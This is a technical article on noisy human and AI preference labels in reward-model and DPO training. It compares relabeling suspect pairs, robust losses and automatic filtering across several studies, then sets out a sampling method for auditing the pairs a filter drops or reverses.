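The best way to find suspected label errors was to pick the examples with the largest training loss. The researchers measured the loss when accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, before the model had memorized the wrong labels. For preference data, the same rule would pick the pairs with the most negative margins.

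The scores below are averages over three runs of each model. The three models differ greatly in size, and two of them could handle question answering. The adaptation layer has no score on question answering because it needs a fixed list of answers.

| Use of the labels | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
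| Three each, majority vote | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| One each, adaptation layer | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.1 | – |
| One each, bootstrapping | 81.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 28.6 |
| One each, then relabel 1,000 suspects | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| Best available label on all 12,000 (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

Labeling every example three times gave the worst result for all 11 combinations of task and model. This agrees with the earlier break-even calculation. New examples were free here, so ρ was zero, and three labels per item are never worthwhile in that case. The test was even slightly biased toward majority voting, because the extra labels came from the same pool of votes that often determined the correct answer.

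The evidence for relabeling suspects is weaker. It beat ordinary single labeling by 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points on the four tasks, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 points. Averaging over runs and models reduces that noise, but if the runs were independent, the standard errors of the four gains are still about 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 2.6 points. No single gain is clearly more than chance. Relabeling came out ahead in 10 of the 11 combinations, which is some evidence of a small real gain, although combinations that share a dataset aren't independent tests.

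Whether relabeling beat denoising depended on the task. The adaptation layer, a denoising method, beat relabeling by 0.2 points on offensive language and 0.1 on inference, while relabeling beat the best denoising method by 0.6 points on each of the other two tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that denoising works best on simple classification. Relabeling also led narrowly, 55.2 to 55.0, on an additional task, which had 28 possible answers. A preference label has only two possible answers, as does the offensive-language task, where denoising had its largest lead over relabeling.

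The last row of the table shows that even replacing every label with the best available one would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so no method could have gained much. Preference data with a flip rate near 25 percent may leave more room for improvement.

### Choosing the suspects

Relabeling helped only when the researchers chose the examples well. With their mid-sized model, relabeling 1,000 random examples instead of the 1,000 suspect ones led to lower scores than no relabeling.

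| Mid-sized model | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabeling, 12,000 examples | 81.4 | 48.5 | 57.2 | 6.90 |
| Relabel 1,000 suspects | 81.6 | 48.9 | 57.4 | 6.95 |
| Relabel 1,000 random examples | 80.9 | 48.0 | 55.8 | 6.41 |

The 2,000 extra labels could have gone to 2,000 new examples, and most randomly chosen labels need no correction.

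On the sentiment task, 57 percent of the labels that the large-loss rule flagged differed from the best available label. This means the researchers bought 2,000 labels to recheck about 570 errors, or 3.5 per error. The share of flagged labels that differed was 60 percent for a rule that averages the model's margins over all of training, but only 19 percent for one that averages its confidence in the recorded label. These two rules are based on nearly the same reasoning, yet they flagged almost entirely different examples. A team should have people check a few dozen flagged pairs before paying for a thousand.

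The 1,000 suspect examples were a default choice. When the researchers varied the split on the sentiment task, they got the best score by labeling 8,000 examples once and rechecking 2,000 of them. Deleting the flagged examples instead of relabeling them lowered the score, but the comparison wasn't equal, because deletion left the last 2,000 available labels unused.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the sentiment test with artificial noise, replacing 20 percent of the best labels according to a fixed table of confusions. All eight denoising and relabeling methods scored between 56.1 and 57.0, and uncorrected single labels scored 56.6. Their figures give little support to their conclusion that denoising works as intended on artificial noise but may fail on real errors. With the same model and the natural labels, the eight methods scored between 56.5 and 57.4, an equally wide range.

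*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides better evidence. It artificially flipped preference labels based on response length. Once the flip rate reached 20 percent, a robust loss called Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO.

### Human and automatic curation at Skywork AI

Skywork AI's project gives the clearest comparison of human and automatic judges on preference data. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model trained on a filtered seed set, then added pairs from a random sample of unverified pairs. In one version, a group of language models chose which new pairs to keep, and in another, people chose.

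Automatic curation raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which the researchers say could be chance variation in training. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. When they showed the language models similar pairs that people had already labeled, automatic curation improved by 0.9 points.

A second experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with. The seed reward model scored 71.0.

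| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with guidelines, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but made the final judgment themselves.

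The same annotators handled all three conditions, each on a different set of pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore explain all of the 0.4-point gain from bare responses, but not all of the 3.2-point gain.

This suggests that relabeling under the original conditions may achieve little. An annotator who can look up whether 1900 was a leap year is less likely to repeat the first annotator's mistake. But checking takes longer, and the experiment compared gains without holding cost equal.

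The experiments also compared kinds of curation, all using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and didn't compare relabeling with a reweighted loss. The paper also surveys existing reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-27B language model, where the variants with modified losses all had lower average scores than the original Skywork model. Liu and colleagues caution that this result applies only to that family, and the survey didn't test how well losses handle noisy labels.

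The project also found that more data didn't make up for poor labels, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result. Training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the seed model, while adding curated pairs steadily improved performance. A model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

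The two results are compatible. With 12,000 examples, Chen and colleagues' models could still learn a lot from new ones. A reward model that has already seen many preference pairs has less to gain from more. Language models also labeled much of the public preference data, and errors shared by those models don't average out as the dataset grows.

### Targeted human labels in RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to reach the quality of a fully human-labeled dataset by paying people to judge only a small share of the pairs. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The method works as follows:

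1. Have a language model, GPT-4o, label every pair, and train a reward model on its labels.
2. Sort the pairs by margin, from those where the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o's label to those where it disagrees most strongly.
3. Plot the sorted margins and find the two places where the curve bends sharply. Before the first bend, the "elbow", most labels are right. After the second, the "knee", many are wrong.
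4. Take the margin at the elbow and find the pair whose margin is equally large but negative. Reverse the labels beyond this "reflection point" automatically, and have people start judging pairs there.
5. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look safest. Then sort the pairs again and repeat.

The researchers ran these rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled roughly 9,700 dialogue pairs (6 percent of the full dataset) and roughly 6,500 summary pairs (7 percent).

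They trained language models with DPO on the resulting labels, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the trained models' answers against those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Share from people | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 0% | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 6–7% | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 6–7% | 58.1 | 62.3 |
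| All human | 100% | 55.7 | 60.2 |

These results are less impressive than they look because the study collected no new human judgments. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and the researchers altered them before the experiments. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed every label it contradicted (25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels), and treated the result as the truth in every experiment.

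Xu and colleagues reversed the labels so that old annotation errors wouldn't count against their method. But the resulting labels always match the output of a reward model trained on the whole dataset, so another reward model can learn them far more easily than real human choices. RLTHF's final reward model matched these labels on 91.8 percent of dialogue test pairs, whereas Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers only about 63 percent of the time.

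Real annotators would make mistakes on exactly the pairs this method sends them. If 60 percent of GPT-4o's labels in a batch are wrong, the simulated annotators correct all of those errors. Annotators who are right 75 percent of the time would leave a quarter of the batch wrong, and the method would then count each of those errors four times.

The study's most useful evidence for choosing between relabeling and reweighting is an experiment that removed parts of the method. After five rounds that started from a weaker AI labeler, the full method reached 87.7 percent accuracy on dialogue. Without any human labels, it reached 75.7 percent. With human labels, but without repeating them or setting aside doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8 percent. On summaries, the three figures were 83.7, 75.2 and 76.0 percent.

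Human labels added almost nothing until training gave them extra weight, because they made up a small share of the data and the AI's errors on similar pairs outweighed them. The paper describes the random-selection baseline as a plain mixture of AI and human labels, so some of RLTHF's advantage over it may come from weighting the human labels rather than from choosing better pairs.

The reversed labels also offer a small test of automatic correction on natural noise. When DPO was trained on them instead of the original labels, its win rate rose from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on dialogue and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on summaries. As with the other automatic methods, a higher win rate doesn't show that most of the labels had been wrong before they were reversed.

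### Robust losses and automatic cleaning on natural noise

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared a robust loss with automatic cleaning on preference data, without artificially flipping any labels. They tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models and removed a pair when more than half the models preferred the rejected response.

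The next table shows the average score a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's answers. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of responses to harmful prompts, labeled by people and AI together. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Robust DPO, all pairs | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
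| Plain DPO, suspects removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Plain DPO, suspects reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Robust DPO, suspects removed | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Robust DPO did worse than plain DPO on all four datasets. Even when trained on data from which the committee had removed suspect examples, it scored below plain DPO trained on the uncleaned data. Chowdhury and colleagues, however, found that robust DPO did better than plain DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data.

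A poorly chosen flip rate could explain the difference. Yeh and Li don't report the rate they used for robust DPO, and Luo and colleagues found in simulations that a wrong rate can make robust DPO less accurate than plain DPO. The comparison is therefore a reason not to use robust DPO with default settings, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned version would do worse.

The committee's results may be somewhat inflated, because reward models chose the pairs and another reward model scored the answers. GPT-4o also compared answers on 200 prompts per dataset, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 65 to 77 percent of the time.

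Removing suspect pairs worked better than reversing their labels. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee had flagged. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. Another human label wouldn't help either, unless annotators could reject the whole pair.

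Automatic cleaning is also cheap. Yeh and Li estimate that having GPT-4o judge all 160,800 training pairs in the dialogue data costs about $350. At $0.50 a label, that would buy 700 human judgments, fewer than one for every 200 pairs. Human relabeling can compete only if it concentrates on pairs where automatic judges fail.

Teams that already have repeated human labels can also use them for reweighting. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this with MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They combined the votes with the Dawid–Skene method, dropped the resulting ties, and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agreed.

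On MultiPref, their method raised a DPO-trained model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult prompts from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Most of the gain came from combining the votes with Dawid–Skene instead of a simple vote. Dawid–Skene without the agreement weights gave a win rate of 45.4 percent, while a simple vote with the weights gave 42.5 percent, lower than plain DPO. Dawid–Skene classed 29 percent of the pairs as ties, against 12 percent for the simple vote, so the model trained on its labels learned from fewer pairs.

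Every version in that study used the same human labels, so it doesn't show whether the extra votes were worth buying.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare a robust DPO loss with human relabeling at equal cost on naturally noisy preferences. Papers on robust losses usually compare them with one another. Qu and colleagues review six such methods, including one that treats bad labels as rare outliers and one that uses each response's predictability to find them. All six work with existing labels.

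Studies that do set a budget use it for other decisions. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, divide money between collecting correct answers and collecting judgments of AI-generated answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method for choosing which pairs should get a human label and which an AI label. Neither paper addresses whether to pay for a second human label on a pair that already has one.

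A researcher could run the missing experiment on MultiPref, which already contains four human votes on each of its 10,461 pairs. The researcher would start two training sets with the same 5,000 pairs and one randomly drawn vote on each pair, then add 3,000 votes to each set. In one set, the added votes would label new pairs. In the other, they would provide two more votes on each of the 1,500 most suspect pairs. The researcher would then train on each set once with plain DPO and once with a reweighted loss.

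The reweighted version has to get the extra 3,000 labels too. Otherwise relabeling could win just because its data contains more information, not because it is the better method. If the robust loss needs an estimate of the flip rate, the labels used for that estimate should come out of the same 3,000.

Two more versions of the experiment would help explain the result. Relabeling 1,500 random pairs would separate the value of extra votes from the value of choosing pairs well. The other version would test the cheapest alternative, which is to remove suspect pairs with a committee of reward models and use the labels on new pairs.

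The (1 − 2ε)² discount gives a testable prediction. The table shows how much spending the price of 3,000 labels would add, measured in clean labels, at three values of the cost ratio ρ. It assumes that annotators are right 75 percent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that training weights each pair by how reliable its votes are.

| Use of 3,000 labels | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
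| New pairs, one label each | 750 | 375 | 125 |
| Two more labels on 1,500 random pairs | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Two more labels on 1,500 suspects, half of them wrong | 600 | 600 | 600 |

For example, if two new annotators agree on 62.5 percent of the suspects and are right in 90 percent of those cases, relabeling adds the equivalent of 0.625 × 0.8² = 0.4 clean labels per suspect, or 600 for 1,500 suspects. Collecting new pairs should work better when they are free, and relabeling suspects should work better once ρ exceeds 0.25. Relabeling would help less if annotators made the same mistakes on hard pairs.

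The experiment would leave 2,461 pairs for testing. Their existing votes come from the same annotators as the training labels and may share the same biases, so a separate group should judge the test pairs under something like Skywork AI's full protocol. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 per preference annotation. At that price, three new judgments on every test pair would cost about $4,900. Careful checking would cost more, but still far less than collecting a new dataset.

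The size of the test set also limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. If two models rank 15 percent of the test pairs differently, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is about √(0.15 / 2,461), or 0.8 percentage points. Only gaps above about 1.5 points would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a gap of half a point, the size of most of Chen and colleagues' gains, would take about 23,000 test pairs, even if the training were repeated many times.

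Experiments should report results separately for pairs in which the longer response is worse, because neither reweighting nor relabeling by the same annotators is likely to correct a bias toward length that all the annotators share.

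## Checking the pairs that were discarded or down-weighted

A filter's mistakes go unnoticed because nobody collects another label on a pair after dropping it. The next model trains without the dropped label, so its predictions differ from that label more than the last model's did. Automatic filters, such as the committee of reward models that Yeh and Li tested, don't require a person to look at the dropped pairs.

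### Two rounds of filtering

Suppose 1,000 pairs contain questions about mixing household cleaners. In each pair, one response gives thorough instructions and the other correctly warns that the mixture releases a poisonous gas. Hurried annotators choose the instructions in 600 pairs, and careful ones choose the warning in 400. After each round of training, a filter drops the 20 percent of pairs whose labels agree least with the model's predictions.

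| | Labels for the instructions | Labels for the warning | Model's probability for the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After one round | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| After two rounds | 600 | 40 | 94% |

The filter has dropped 360 labels, all of them correct. If the team applies the same filter to its held-out pairs, the model's agreement with them also rises from 60 to 94 percent, which looks like progress. Rescoring the dropped pairs won't restore them, because the model now assigns their labels a probability of 6 percent, down from 40.

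Down-weighting slows this process but doesn't change its direction. If the team halves the weight of the 400 contradicted labels in each round, the model's probability for the instructions rises to 75 percent and then to 86 percent.

Using a larger model as the filter may make the problem worse. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic labeling errors more than smaller ones did.

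### What filters tend to lose

Unusual examples with correct labels are easy to mistake for errors. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm that flagged a photograph showing only part of an old sewing machine and another of a runway seen from inside an airplane, but human reviewers confirmed both original labels. If longer answers are usually better, a preference filter can make the same mistake when an annotator rightly chooses a correct one-word answer.

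Filters also remove minority preferences. If 80 percent of careful annotators prefer a friendly tone and 20 percent a formal one, dropping every label that contradicts the model's prediction leaves data in which everyone prefers the friendly tone.

In early experiments by Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting. The team therefore prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when annotators couldn't tell which response was better. This may produce a more consistent reward model, but it leaves less evidence about questions people disagree on.

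A filter can also reduce the share of a whole category of prompts. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a training set from five public preference datasets. They kept a pair if its prompt was well written, its chosen response scored highly, and a reward model agreed with the label. Most of the pairs came from one of the five datasets, TuluDPO. In one of the paper's breakdowns, reasoning prompts made up 9.1 percent of TuluDPO and 5.6 percent of the filtered set. In another, the figures were 19.0 and 5.8 percent.

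The filtered set did worse than TuluDPO on an instruction-following test. The researchers then restored about 17,000 pairs, mainly on math and code, and 3,000 more on reasoning and finding information. With one of their models, the score rose from 79.4 to 81.1, slightly above TuluDPO's 80.4. The reward model supported the label of every restored pair, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairs with contradicted labels were also worth restoring.

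### How many labels a reward model contradicts

In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70 to 80 percent of the labels. TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs, so a filter that dropped every pair where the model disagreed with the label would remove roughly 55,000 to 82,000 of them.

Djuhera and colleagues call the reward model independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the datasets it scored, and TuluDPO contains many of the same prompts. No human checked the pairs on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed. You can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of them was right, as this calculation for 75 percent agreement shows. It assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the annotators'.

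| Accuracy of the reward model | Implied accuracy of the labels | Correct labels among those it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 73% |
| 90% | 81% | 33% |
| 95% | 78% | 16% |

Nearly three quarters of the dropped labels would be correct if the reward model were 80 percent accurate, compared with about a sixth if it were 95 percent accurate.

Dropping the contradicted pairs raised average scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both models tested. This is good evidence that the filter raises average performance, but an average over common tasks can rise even when the filter removes most of the correct labels on a rare task.

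Discarding much more data can also work, depending on the training method. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept the third of UltraFeedback in which the responses to each prompt were good and similar in quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that needs no frozen copy of the model. Training on this third gave better results than training on the full dataset on four of five measures with SimPO, but worse results on all five with DPO.

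### Labels that disagree with a reference answer

Lee and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two sources of labels, neither of them human, could identify mistakes. GPT-4 had scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and the researchers scored them again by their similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. They selected the 1 percent of prompts on which the two sets of scores agreed least and trained models on each set.

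The reference-based scores gave better results on six of eight measures, mostly by small margins. The largest gap in their favor was a win rate of 28.8 percent against 25.6 percent. In a separate experiment with three training runs, win rates on that benchmark had a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points across runs, so these results are weak evidence that the reference-based scores were more accurate.

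One of the prompts shows how such a check can find a real mistake. It asked for a short answer to the question of who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 gave the correct response, "LaVern Baker", a score of 2.75, but gave 3.25 to a response that named Cher and then answered an unrelated question. The reference-based method gave the correct response a perfect score. Similarity to a reference works well when there is only one right answer, but it could penalize a good poem for differing from the reference poem.

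### Skywork's reversed discards

In a Skywork AI project, Liu and colleagues selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, then reversed labels among the 14 million they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, with gains on all seven benchmarks.

The discarded pairs contained useful information, but many of the reversals could still have been wrong. Suppose 35 percent of the labels in a million discarded pairs were correct. Reversing every label would make 65 percent correct. If the remaining errors were random, the million labels would be worth 90,000 clean ones under the (1 − 2ε)² discount. The model could therefore improve even though the team had reversed 350,000 correct labels.

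The researchers checked the filter more directly by asking people to judge random samples of the pairs it had kept and the pairs it had reversed. They compared filters based on several reward models.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
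| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the human-guided rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both newer models | 86% | 92% |

With the best filter, people disagreed with 8 percent of the reversals. With the earlier models, they disagreed with about 40 percent, and combining two of those models was no better than using the larger one alone. The paper doesn't report the sample sizes, so the margin of error is unknown, but the gap between the best and worst filters is large.

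The benefit of reversing discarded pairs also depended on human guidance. After eight rounds with human-guided labels, adding the reversed pairs raised the average score from 79.0 to 83.0. When only AI models did the filtering, the same step raised the score from 74.2 to 74.5 after the eighth round, but lowered it in six of the eight rounds. A team without human-verified labels therefore has little reason to expect that reversing its own discarded pairs will help as much as it did for Skywork.

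### Human checks of flagged labels

Northcutt and colleagues ran one of the largest human checks of suspect labels, on ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. Their algorithm estimated how often annotators confused each category with every other, then flagged the labels that were least likely under a model's predictions. Five crowd workers reviewed each selected item, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

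On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. The rate was 15 percent for the MNIST handwritten digits, 20 percent for the CIFAR-10 images, and 90 percent for the AudioSet recordings. Dropping every flagged item from CIFAR-10 would have removed 221 correct labels along with 54 wrong ones.

Replacing labels automatically would have caused even more mistakes. The algorithm flagged 5,440 ImageNet labels, of which 2,916 were wrong. Most workers chose the algorithm's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of these. For the other wrong labels, workers thought that both labels fit or that neither did, or they couldn't agree.

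For QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches, the algorithm flagged 6.8 million labels, too many to review. The researchers had workers check a random sample of 2,500 and found that 1,870 were wrong. This implies that about 5.1 million of the flagged labels were wrong and 1.7 million were correct, with a sampling error of less than 2 percentage points on the error rate. A team with millions of discarded preference pairs can check a random sample in the same way.

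*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three votes from AI judges to decide which of two grammatical corrections was better. The researchers kept pairs with unanimous votes and discarded those with a 2–1 split. Four people then reviewed 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the reviewers reached a consensus, they agreed with the AI label on 77.4 percent of the kept pairs and 57.9 percent of the discarded ones.

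In the sample, 24 of 31 kept labels were right, compared with 11 of 19 discarded labels. The filter seems to have removed less reliable labels, but a difference this size could be chance. More than half of the discarded labels were right, though with so few pairs the true share could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

A filter that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to choose which translations of English sentences into formal logic people should recheck. That worked because the models rarely flagged correct translations. The paper advises checking on a small sample that this holds before using the method with a new dataset or model.

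### The same problem in medicine and law

Checking only the flagged labels shows how often the flags are right, but not how many errors the filter missed, so Northcutt and colleagues present their overall error rate of 3.3 percent as a minimum. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to verify the diagnosis in patients who tested positive.

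For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A screening test correctly identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 170 people who tested positive but only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative, and they find 2 of the 20 cases the test missed. Because the test caught 80 of the 82 confirmed cases, it appears to catch 98 percent of cases, when it actually caught 80 percent.

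The true figure is 80 percent. Doctors examined one in ten of the people who tested negative, so each missed case they found represents ten. Counting the 2 cases as 20 gives 80 out of 100. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for this bias in 1983. It requires at least some people with negative tests to have the biopsy.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to search a company's files for evidence. People read the documents the software selects but may not read the rest. To estimate what the search missed, lawyers use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the rejected documents.

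Suppose a search finds 60,000 relevant documents and rejects 900,000 others. If 15 documents in a sample of 1,500 rejects are relevant, then about 1 percent of all the rejects, or 9,000 documents, are relevant, and the search found about 87 percent of the relevant documents. A small percentage of a large set of preference pairs can also be many pairs, so a preference audit should report the number of pairs affected as well as the percentages.

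### How to audit a filter

An audit needs random samples of both the dropped pairs and the kept ones. If the filter also reversed or down-weighted labels, those pairs need their own samples.

1. Save every pair with its original label, the annotator's identity, the filter's score and the action taken.
2. Draw a random sample from each group and record the chance that each pair had of being chosen.
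3. Mix the samples and randomize the order of the responses. Give each pair to three annotators who haven't seen it before and can't see the old label, the filter's decision or each other's answers.
4. Let annotators report a tie or an unusable pair, and count those answers separately.
5. Compare the majority answer with the original label, then weight the results by the size of each group.

Suppose a filter drops 15,000 of 100,000 pairs, and the team audits 400 dropped pairs and 400 kept ones. For simplicity, assume none of the audited pairs are ties or unusable.

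| Group | Pairs | Audited | Original label judged right | Estimated right labels | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 15,000 | 400 | 140 (35%) | 5,250 | 9,750 |
| Kept | 85,000 | 400 | 352 (88%) | 74,800 | 10,200 |

The 95 percent margin of error for the dropped pairs is about 5 percentage points, so the filter discarded between 4,500 and 6,000 good pairs. At $0.70 a label, three labels on each of the 400 dropped pairs in the sample cost $840. Auditing the kept pairs costs another $840.

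Each audited dropped pair represents 37.5 pairs and each audited kept pair represents 212.5, so the audit results need to be weighted. Although 38.5 percent of the audited labels are wrong, the weighted estimate of the error rate for the full dataset is 20 percent. The filter removed about half of the wrong labels and 7 percent of the right ones.

**Errors by the auditors.** The table treats the new majority answer as correct. If that answer is right with probability A, and r is the share of original labels it supports, the corrected share of sound labels is

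s = (r + A − 1) / (2A − 1)

Three annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority 89.6 percent of the time. Correcting for the majority's errors lowers the estimated share of sound labels among the dropped pairs from 35 to 31 percent and raises it among the kept pairs from 88 to 98 percent. Most of the apparent errors in the kept pairs were therefore the auditors' mistakes. An audit needs careful annotators with time to check facts, even if that means judging fewer pairs.

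The formula also assumes that the auditors make independent errors. In the cleaning-products example, the original annotators chose the correct warning only 40 percent of the time. A majority of three new annotators from that pool would support 35 percent of the dropped labels, even though all of those labels were correct. Chemists, or annotators who had to look up the mixture, would be much more likely to reveal that correct labels had been dropped.

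**When the audit finds no good pairs.** If careful reviewers find no correct labels among n dropped pairs, the team can be 95 percent confident that the true share of correct labels among all dropped pairs is below about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05 for x. For 400 reviewed pairs, it is 0.75 percent, or about 110 of the 15,000 dropped pairs.

That limit applies to the dropped pairs as a whole. A subject that accounts for 1 percent of them would contribute only about four pairs to the sample. Even if all four labels were wrong, as many as half of the dropped labels on that subject could be correct. Rare but important subjects therefore need larger samples of their own, with weights that correct for the oversampling when the results are combined.

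### When to restore pairs or change the filter

If a correct label helps as much as a wrong one hurts, the team should restore a group of dropped pairs when more than half of its labels are correct. Auditors' errors don't change this threshold if they are independent and equally likely in either direction, because they move the measured share of correct labels toward 50 percent but not past it. The team should restore the group without further checks only if the whole confidence interval for that share is above 50 percent.

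The 35 percent in the example is too low to justify restoring all 15,000 pairs, but the average may hide a group that the filter handled badly. Suppose 40 of the 400 audited pairs concerned safety, and 28 of those 40 had sound labels. That is 70 percent, compared with 31 percent for the other pairs, and the confidence interval for the safety pairs runs from about 55 to 82 percent. The filter should then stop dropping safety pairs automatically.

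Restoring those pairs automatically could still be risky. If a wrong safety label does four times as much harm as a right one does good, at least 80 percent of the labels must be right, by the earlier calculation. The sample suggests that the filter dropped about 1,500 safety pairs, so collecting three new labels on each would cost $3,150.

For ordinary subjects, replacing the lost pairs is often cheaper than finding them. Labeling 5,250 new pairs once each costs about $3,700 if the pairs themselves are free, while relabeling all 15,000 dropped pairs once each costs $10,500. A cheaper automatic score can narrow the search. Lee and colleagues put the cost of a reference-based score at about half a cent per example, which would come to $75 for all 15,000. The team should test such a score on the audited pairs first.

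When well under half of the labels in a group are correct, reversing all the labels may be better than leaving the pairs out, but only if the audit finds few ties or unusable pairs. Otherwise the pairs should stay out, and the team may need to rewrite the prompts.

The audit should also compare the share of correct labels among the dropped pairs with the share in the whole dataset. In the example, 80 percent of all labels were correct, so about 80 percent would have been correct among pairs dropped at random. Only 35 percent were correct among the pairs the filter dropped, which shows that it was finding errors. If the figure had been close to 80 percent, the team should have turned the filter off.

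This check needs repeating after each round of filtering, because a round can drop more pairs than there are wrong labels left. In the example, about 10,200 wrong labels remain among the 85,000 kept pairs. A second round that drops another 15 percent would remove 12,750 pairs, so even a perfect filter would discard about 2,550 correct labels.
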